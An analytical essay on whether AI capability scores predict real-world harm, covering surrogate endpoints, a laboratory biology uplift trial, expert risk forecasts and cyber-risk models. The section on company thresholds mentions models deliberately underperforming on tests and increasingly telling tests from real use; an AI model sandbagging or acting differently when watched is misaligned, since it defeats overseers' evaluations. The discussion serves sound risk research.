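None of these series measures deaths. They support the inference from capability to harm only for the theft of data and money from poorly defended computers, and at severities far below Steinhardt's lowest threshold of eight million deaths. Even for this kind of theft, harm did not closely track advances in the most capable models. Disclosures of serious flaws rose fivefold within months of Mythos Preview, while the number of exploited flaws barely changed. The clearest rise in breaches came in the autumn, with tools that ran on cheaper models.

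A fivefold rise in breaches means a fivefold rise in the chance of a catastrophe only if the mix of small and large events stays the same. In the Pareto distribution that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to data breaches, a larger α means that very large events make up a smaller share. Suppose that events become five times as common, but most of the extra ones are minor, so that α rises from 1 to 1.3. Events at least 10,000 times the minimum size then become about a third as common as before, because 5 × 10,000^(−0.3) is 0.32. Very large events can also become more common while the total number stays flat, as happened with data breaches from 2007 to 2015.

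The Japanese figures are some evidence against the reassuring version, since large leaks grew faster than small ones. But even a leak of ten million customer records is a different kind of harm from a long blackout or an epidemic. Causing either of those takes attackers who want something other than money and have skills and equipment that a data thief doesn't need. A rise in data theft is weak evidence of how many such people there are.

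Small harms can also change the chance of a large one. System owners who suffer a minor attack may fix the weakness that a worse attack would have used, so safer years could follow a year with many breaches. But when thousands of companies depend on one service, the number of break-ins can stay low for years while the damage a single break-in could do keeps growing.

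## What evidence would tie a capability measure to harm, and how much exists?

Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as stroke, because the outcome can take years to appear. People who infer danger from the ECI or METR's time horizon are using those scores as surrogates. Medical researchers have worked out when a surrogate can be trusted, partly because relying on one had disastrous results.

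### A surrogate that failed

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. As *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains, researchers set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this. They enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already improved the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, before the comparison began.

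The researchers gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo, and stopped after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die from an irregular heartbeat (1.7 to 7.9), according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The usual explanation is that the drugs caused deadly rhythms in scarred hearts with a poor blood supply.

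Doctors then made the opposite mistake when they stopped giving the drugs to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom CAST had not studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* calls this an overgeneralisation, because the patients in the trial had recently had heart attacks and few had received modern treatment to restore blood flow. A link between a measurement and an outcome in one group may not hold in another.

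The statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal conditions for a valid surrogate in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate, T the true outcome and λ_T the rate at which T occurs. In the notation of *Informed decision‐making*, slightly simplified, two of his conditions are

λ_T(t | S) ≠ λ_T(t)

λ_T(t | S, Z) = λ_T(t | S).

The upper line requires S to predict T. The lower line requires that once we know S, also knowing the treatment doesn't change the expected rate of T, so the treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Prentice also required that a treatment which changes S change the average risk of T. Extra heartbeats met the upper condition, since people who had more of them died more often, but failed the lower one, because a patient on flecainide was in more danger than an untreated patient with equally few extra beats.

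For AI, Z could be a developer's release of a model, S the model's benchmark score and T the harm that follows. Suppose one company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and another offers an equally capable model only to customers whose identity it has checked. The two releases would probably lead to different amounts of harm despite the equal scores, so no capability score can meet Prentice's lower condition exactly.

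Few medical surrogates can account for a treatment's full effect on the outcome they stand in for, either. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard "very high, and probably unrealistic". It is also hard to test. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* describes a throat-cancer trial in which researchers checked whether treatment still affected five-year survival after adjusting for which patients had relapsed or died in the first two or three years. They found no significant effect and judged the standard met, but a small trial can easily miss a real effect. A more practical standard for a capability score is that it predict the size of a change in harm, with a known margin of error.

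### Breaks that cancel

Econometricians have a way to ask whether breaks in several series belong together. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, discusses "co-breaking" as a way to remove structural breaks from a forecast. Series co-break if each one has a break but some weighted combination of them has none. If the series shift by d_1, …, d_n at some date, the weights w must satisfy

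w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n = 0.

In an invented example, the ECI's slope rises from 8 points a year to 15, as it roughly did in 2024, and the yearly growth in some kind of AI incident rises from 10% to 24%. Both series break, but incident growth minus twice the ECI's slope stays at −6 (10 − 16 before the break and 24 − 30 after it).

One shared break is very weak evidence, because some weight will always cancel it. If incident growth had risen only from 10% to 11%, a weight of one-seventh would have cancelled the break. The next break will test the relationship. If the ECI's slope then rises from 15 to 25, a weight of two implies that incident growth will reach 44%. Growth of 27% would mean the relationship was wrong or something else had changed too.

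Any n series with k independent breaks have at least n − k separate combinations without a break. With two series and two independent breaks, no such combination is guaranteed, so finding one is informative. Adding a third series for defences to save the relationship guarantees such a combination again, so testing the relationship then requires a third independent break.

*Co-breaking* (Hendry and Massmann, 2007) emphasises the concept's importance for policy analysis, and it matters in the same way for proposals to pace AI. A government that slows capability growth to reduce harm needs capability and harm to keep moving together when its own policy causes the change.

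### Five questions

Together with the fentanyl case, these ideas suggest five things to ask of any claimed link between capability and harm.

| Question | Fentanyl in the US after 2013 | What would answer it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: which step towards harm changed? | The illicit supply became far more potent | An experiment in which people with AI complete that step more often |
| Dose and response: does more of the cause bring more harm? | Deaths rose as laboratories identified more fentanyl | A similar ratio of harm to capability across several model releases |
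| Timing: does harm follow after a plausible delay? | Deaths rose within about a year | A rise after a delay that someone stated in advance |
| Variation: does harm rise most where exposure is greatest? | Deaths rose first in states with white-powder heroin | Larger rises where access is easier or systems are weaker |
| Defences: what did people do to prevent harm? | Naloxone spread slowly | Counts of blocked attempts as well as successful ones |

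Research on AI and biological weapons has often struggled to establish what evidence would tie capability to harm. The 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that determining whether AI raises the risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. The studies available then were mostly early, speculative or limited in method. Researchers have since run a large experiment.

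### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much access to AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, or a safe task that requires the same skills. The largest one in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

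The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

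Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%.

The trial therefore gives good evidence against those models having a very large effect on novices, such as a fivefold rise, but little evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

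Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

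People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture.

AI helps novices much more with tasks done entirely on a screen than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems related to biosecurity. The interval, 2.63 to 6.87, does not quite overlap the pooled interval from the laboratory. Four of the sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

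Together, the two studies resemble a test of whether accuracy on on-screen biology tasks is a good surrogate for success in the laboratory. With access to AI, accuracy improved about fourfold, while laboratory success improved much less and perhaps not at all. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and tasks. But it is a direct reason not to infer laboratory skill from a biology benchmark, and laboratory skill is itself only a surrogate for attacks.

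The trial also leaves out most of the misuse model. It concerns p, the chance of technical success, for people whom researchers paid to try. It can't show whether AI would lead more people to make an attempt, and participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or get past anyone who wanted to stop them. They were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from AI. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also studied newcomers and was far smaller.

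### The models have moved on

Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39. By June 2026 the best ECI score was more than 12 points above GPT-5's, so the trial provides little evidence about the best current models.

The kind of help AI gives has changed, as well as the amount. In the 2025 trial, participants mostly asked a chatbot questions. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now do some biological design work by running specialised software themselves, and an expert can use them to try far more designs than before. Repeating the trial with newer models would measure whether chatbots had become better tutors, but it could miss this change entirely, because novices doing lab work were not limited by the number of designs they could test.

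In METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, proposes running a new one about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with the cost of a leading biology benchmark. He thinks the scarce resource is skilled staff, and the trial took four people more than a year. Righetti is unsure whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI helps in the real world. They could understate it because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI (40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture), whereas an attacker could practise for longer. They could also overstate it, because the researchers supplied materials that an attacker would have to find.

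Regular trials using the same tasks would let researchers estimate how success depends on AI capability, which a single trial cannot do. If success with AI rose from 5% to 8%, 15%, 30% and 50% over five trials as models improved, researchers could also look for the kind of threshold an S-curve produces. They already have a baseline for people without AI, which experts had argued about for years.

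### Asking experts what would follow

No experiment can connect laboratory skill to epidemics, so researchers have asked people to judge the connection. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some capability.

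In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% for the year. The median forecast was 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. These risks equal about one epidemic every 330 years and one every 67 years.

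The experts also judged the effect of safeguards, but in a different scenario, so their answers don't show how far safeguards would lower the 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that the scenario with safeguards required frontier models to be closed, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply if anyone can download a model with the same skill.

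These answers put numbers on a dose, a response and the effect of defences, which few other sources do, but nobody can check them against events. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years is 97% at a rate of 0.3% a year, and still 86% at 1.5%. Even at the higher rate, we would have to wait almost 200 years for a 95% chance of seeing one.

We can check whether forecasters acted on their own conditional estimates, though. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the conditional forecast was right, estimates of the risk should then have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

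Experts had associated a model passing this test with a fivefold rise in risk, but their estimate did not visibly rise after o3 passed it. The institute's next survey began later that year and covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%, for an event defined slightly more broadly. The two surveys did not have the same group of respondents, and some may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided that the test mattered less once a model had passed it.

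The respondents also predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they saw them. Their median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest at 8% and 16%. Because specialists misjudged a single trial in their own field by this much, their estimates for the longer path from a benchmark to an epidemic should have wide uncertainty ranges.

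After learning the results, the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their median risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered how they would respond to a future trial. Their median risk was about 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie close to a straight line,

yearly risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × s,

where s is the share of novices who succeed. It gives 0.3% at s = 5%, 0.7% at 25% and 1.2% at 50%.

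The constant 0.2% can be read as risk unrelated to novices, such as the risk from laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled biologists. On that reading, a fivefold rise in novices' success raises the total risk only a little more than twofold, because it multiplies only the novices' share. A claim about dose and response should take this form, and this one would mean that a break in novices' skill produces a smaller break in the rate of epidemics. But the line summarises respondents' opinions, and in the initial survey the middle half of their estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

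A conditional forecast may also include effects other than those of the capability it is conditioned on. An expert who imagines AI that matches virologists may also imagine better AI of every kind, including agents that order materials and tools that help defenders. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then reflect all of these changes, and a government that removed only the virology skill should not expect to eliminate the whole rise.

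### From a hacking puzzle to a probability

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, breaks the path to harm into steps and asks experts about each one. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), considered a criminal group that sends targeted emails to a large American company, installs malicious software and then steals money or data. The study looked only at whether the group manages to create and deploy the software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of that at 25% without AI.

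The researchers then chose five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, and for these five the times ranged from 7 to 330 minutes. For each puzzle, experts estimated the chance that the criminals would succeed if the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve was that one. The experts wrote down their estimates, discussed them in two groups and then revised them.

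For a puzzle that took the fastest team 123 minutes, the five experts whose answers counted settled on 40%, 32%, 45%, 30% and 30%, an average of 35.4%. That is 1.42 times the 25% baseline, so if every other step stays the same, that model would make the attack succeed about 1.4 times as often. The individual answers imply between 1.2 and 1.8 times.

Several judgements went into that number:

- The 25% starting point came from forecasters, so an error there carries through to every later figure.
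- The experts had to decide what a puzzle reveals about crime. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles. Their averages were 39% and 30%.
- Solving time was a doubtful measure of difficulty. The average for an easier puzzle, which took 42 minutes, was slightly higher at 36%. One expert thought the 123-minute puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity.
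- Seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the task.

The experts' estimates for a model that could solve even the hardest of these puzzles ranged from 40% to 65%, or 1.6 to 2.6 times the starting point. The experts disagreed mostly about how to interpret the scores, so more precise scores would not have resolved the disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help.

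SaferAI later extended the method to complete attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised that loss. No single factor accounted for most of the rise across the nine models, which supports the view that benchmarks of technical skill leave out much of the risk.

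Human experts estimated only one of the nine risk models, which covers a ransomware attack on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight models by playing five simulated experts. On the model that both had estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, estimates of attackers, attempts and damage that were each 70% too low would make the total too low by a factor of 37. In places, the human and simulated estimates of the added risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

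AI lowers the estimated risk in two of the models, but this may be partly an artefact. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to slow skilled attackers down, but also often ignored rare, very large losses in the starting estimates. Suppose an attack causes a loss of $1 million 90% of the time and $100 million 10% of the time, for an average of $10.9 million. If an estimator doubles the usual loss to $2 million but forgets the rare one, the average becomes $2 million, and the calculated risk falls by more than 80%.

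The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, and they don't project how defences will improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree, because a critic can replace one number and see how much the total changes. They would provide evidence of how harm changes with AI capability if SaferAI published predictions of attacks and losses before each new AI model appeared, then compared them with a count such as Japan's breach reports.

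### What a company threshold assumes

Leading developers use capability thresholds to make decisions about dangerous models. A company names a capability, such as giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon, and treats the risk as intolerable if a model has it and safeguards are inadequate. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these companies, describes three ways to test for such capabilities, each based on a different assumption about the link to harm.

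| Assessment | What testers do | Assumption about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe | Lower scores mean less danger, and the older model really was safe |
| Bottleneck | Check whether the model can supply a skill that attackers lack | Experts have found a step that attackers can't get around |
| Threat simulation | Have people attempt a safe version of the attack with and without the model | The participants and tasks resemble real attackers and attacks |

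Relative assessments depend most on benchmarks being good surrogates, and there is direct evidence against some of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software, among the common benchmarks. But a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in one version of SWE-bench. The forum also suggests perplexity, which is another way to express pretraining loss, but a company that compared only the losses of GPT-4o and o3 would have missed most of the improvement between them.

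A bottleneck assessment can be tested, and the 2025 laboratory trial is consistent with the claim that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back. But other attackers may not face the same bottleneck. A group with money could hire a technician, and a trained biologist would already have the skill.

The laboratory trial is close to a threat simulation, which the forum considers the most direct of the three. The forum also helped fund the trial. Such tests take months, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A company that relies on these tests will therefore usually have to make decisions about a new model using evidence from an older one.

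All three can fail if the model behaves differently in a test than in real use. The forum tells developers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. That check may be getting harder. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the test environment looks fake to them.

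Even if a test showed perfectly whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, outsiders would still have no measurement of how often harm occurs. Suppose a model just above the threshold is available to 1,000 vetted researchers, while one just below it is free to 100 million people. The second could easily cause more harm because there would be far more attempts to misuse it. Murray and colleagues make a related criticism, that a company that never estimates risk can't calculate how much its safeguards reduce it or show that they are sufficient. A threshold can still be a sensible rule for when to take precautions, since that decision doesn't require knowing the exact rate of harm.

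### The missing records

Existing evidence focuses most on mechanism, while evidence on dose and response comes mainly from judgement. Evidence on timing and variation is largely missing because it requires records of harm that researchers can match to particular releases, places and victims.

Insurance claims could supply some of this evidence for cybercrime. An insurer knows how many customers it covers, what each one lost and often how well each one protects its systems. If an insurer covers 10,000 similar organisations and 2% make a claim in a normal year, a 20% rise would take the total from 200 claims to 240. Chance alone typically changes the total by about 20 claims between two normal years, so the rise would be hard to distinguish from noise. If several insurers combined records for 100,000 organisations, the rise would be 400 claims and the chance variation only about 63. They could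 then check whether claims rose more among customers who install security updates late, which would be expected if AI helps attackers exploit published flaws faster.

Information on what attackers do is scarcer. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. AI developers have some of the missing information, because they know which accounts they banned, what those users asked for and which model they used. If developers reported this information in a common format, along with total use, researchers could see whether attempts rise after a release or just move from an old model to the new one. But an attacker who switched to a downloaded model would disappear from the developer's records and might become more dangerous.

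Near misses would help most with the rarest harms. A company that sells synthetic DNA can count the suspicious orders it refuses, and a hospital can count the intrusions it stops before anyone loses access to patient records. If refused orders tripled in the year after a new model became widely available, regulators would have reason to suspect that attempts had increased, even if no biological attacks had occurred. They would also need to know how many orders companies had screened and whether companies had changed their definition of a suspicious order.

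## How far should a capability break move a historical base rate?

The records that could tie AI capability to harm will take years to build up, and governments, insurers and AI developers need a catastrophe rate to plan with before then. They can calculate one by turning their doubts into numbers. Let r be the old rate, q the probability that the capability break brings a break in harm, and k the multiple by which harm would then rise. (In the misuse model, q and k stood for other things.) The expected rate is

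r × (1 − q + qk).

The rate stays the same with probability 1 − q and becomes k times as high with probability q. The table starts from Steinhardt's rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill at least 10% of humanity.

| q | k | Multiplier | Expected rate per year | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 | 0.002 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.0038 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.011 | 22% |
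| 0.1 | 100 | 10.9 | 0.022 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0015 | 4% |

Even a small chance that the old rate no longer holds matters a great deal if the change would be large. If there is a probability q that the rate has risen k-fold, and it is otherwise unchanged, the expected rate is double the old one when q is 1/(k − 1). That is about 11% if k is 10 but only about 1% if k is 100. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing has changed, but thinks that a change would be a hundredfold increase, should therefore plan with about twice the old rate.

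The expected rate can also mislead. It is twice as high with q = 0.1 and k = 100 as with q = 0.5 and k = 10, yet the chance of seeing any catastrophe in 25 years is lower. In the hundredfold case, there is a 90% chance that nothing has changed and a 10% chance that catastrophes now happen every five years on average. Those repeated catastrophes raise the expected rate without making the first one much more likely. An insurer who pays for every event needs the expected rate, but someone asking whether civilisation will get through the next 25 years needs the chance of at least one catastrophe, shown in the last column.

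If AI improves vaccines or helps to prevent wars, k could be below 1. But the good and bad possibilities do not cancel evenly, because a rate can't fall by more than 100%. A 10% chance that k is 10 adds 0.9 to the multiplier. Canceling that would require a 90% chance that AI ends all catastrophes of this size.

The value of k depends on the old rate r as well as on AI. If AI adds catastrophes at a yearly rate a and leaves the other causes unchanged, then k = 1 + a/r. With a = 0.018, k is 10 if the old rate is 0.002, but 19 if the old rate is really 0.001. An error of that size is quite possible, since Steinhardt's figure rests on about one expected event in five centuries.

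### What each side puts into the formula

Sceptics mostly argue for a low q. If harm depends on who deploys AI, what they let it do and how well others defend themselves, a steeper ECI trend is a poor reason to expect more deaths. Sceptics can also argue for a low k, because better information is little help to a would-be attacker who lacks laboratory skill, and defenders get the new models too.

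People who accept the inference tend to rely on a large k. A capability threshold or a loss of control over AI systems could multiply the rate many times over, so even a modest q can raise the expected rate substantially. Someone who thinks a break in harm is unlikely can therefore expect a higher rate of catastrophe than someone who gives it even odds. A q of 5% and a k of 100 give a multiplier of about 6, twice the multiplier from a q of 50% and a k of 5.

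Few people in the public argument give either number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is a claim about *a*, but a reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% or 30%.

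### What forecasters' answers imply

The closest thing to an estimate of the multiplier comes from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel's organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They asked about a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and about one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

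| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Steinhardt's rate covers all causes, so the fivefold ratio for AI risk can't serve as its multiplier. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. With slow progress, experts attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of about 7%. Total risk therefore roughly doubles, although medians of separate questions need not add up. A multiplier of 2 could mean that harm is certain to double, or that it has a 10% chance of rising elevenfold and otherwise stays the same. The survey therefore can't separate the chance of a rise (q) from its size (k).

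The experts also seem to start from a lower r. At Steinhardt's historical rate of 0.002 a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2100 is about 14%. The median expert gave 10% when the question did not specify how fast AI would progress, and 15% for the rapid scenario. So even with AI as good as the best humans, these experts expect about as much danger as Steinhardt's rate implies. If AI accounts for 10 of the 15 points, the other causes amount to about 0.0007 a year, a third of his rate. The experts may be giving more weight to the quieter decades since 1950. Their disagreement with Steinhardt over r is about as large as the effect they expect from AI.

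The gap between a capable assistant and a machine that can match anyone is also far larger than the breaks in the ECI so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the ECI itself. In September, four leading AI models forecast that the best ECI score would be 176 six months later. Their median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%, out of 1.1% for all causes. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the AI-caused risk was 1.42 times as high. That adds about 0.2 percentage points, which raises the total risk by less than a fifth.

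AI models now do as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the skills that researchers still need to test. The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

### Starting from other reference classes

Instead of adjusting the rate of past wars and plagues, a forecaster can look for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of such comparisons and worked out how often each kind of event ended in extinction or something like it. These are the weighted averages for a 50-year period:

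| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average | A reason he gives for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct | 6.7% | Biological extinctions may have different causes |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | No one has ever observed a human extinction |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car is unlike a misaligned AI |
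| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | The extrapolation is hard to defend |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | An AI that pursues goals may do more damage |

His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them.

The figure for inventions shows how much such numbers depend on judgement. Freitas-Groff used a standard starting assumption, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, under which n inventions without an extinction give the next one a risk of 0.5/(n + 1). Counting 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping them into seven kinds gives about 6%. These are close to the lowest and highest figures in that class. Another common prior, which treats every probability as equally likely, would nearly double both estimates.

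His range, spread over 50 years, is 0.000002 to 0.0036 a year. Adding that to Steinhardt's 0.002 gives a multiplier between 1.001 and 2.8. The true multiplier on these assumptions would be higher, because AI could also kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject using historical base rates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. They argue that nothing can be learned from animal extinctions, among other reference classes, about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no reference class is perfect and that the problem is one of degree, but they think extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the historical record that an estimate derived from that record can't justify a policy.

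Freitas-Groff anticipated this kind of objection, that each side will pick the reference class it likes. He answers that the comparison at least shows what a high estimate depends on, which in his data is mostly the analogy with what humans did to other animals. That seems a fair defence of using the method to find out why people disagree, but it gives little support to any single number. He calls the work rough himself and advises readers to adjust the results.

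### Which forecasters to believe

If neither history nor theory settles the numbers, one could look to people who have forecast well before. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For 2030 the figures were 0.01% and 0.35%, a 35-fold difference. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's smaller study of people who disagreed about that risk, in which all of the concerned participants were experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

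The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, but they are not a basis for deciding whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy did not correlate significantly with forecasters' views of the long-term risks. Assuming no change was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, and so was extending the current trend.

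Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record could not settle this anyway. A forecaster could exaggerate every rare risk a thousandfold and still have an excellent record. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

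The arithmetic is correct, but underestimates are also hard to detect until the event happens. If the true rate is 0.002 a year, then in 998 years out of 1,000 a forecaster who reports 0.0002 will score slightly better than one who reports 0.002.

The definition of catastrophe can matter more than the choice of forecaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If those risks were independent, at least one such outcome would be about 85% likely. But the survey counted $100 billion in losses or the collapse of privacy as catastrophic, as well as a million deaths.

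For smaller disasters, the usual order reverses, and superforecasters give higher probabilities than experts. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters' doubts are evidently about the step from such a disaster to one that kills a tenth of humanity, rather than about AI risk in general.

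### Did forecasts of harm err in the same way as forecasts of capability?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

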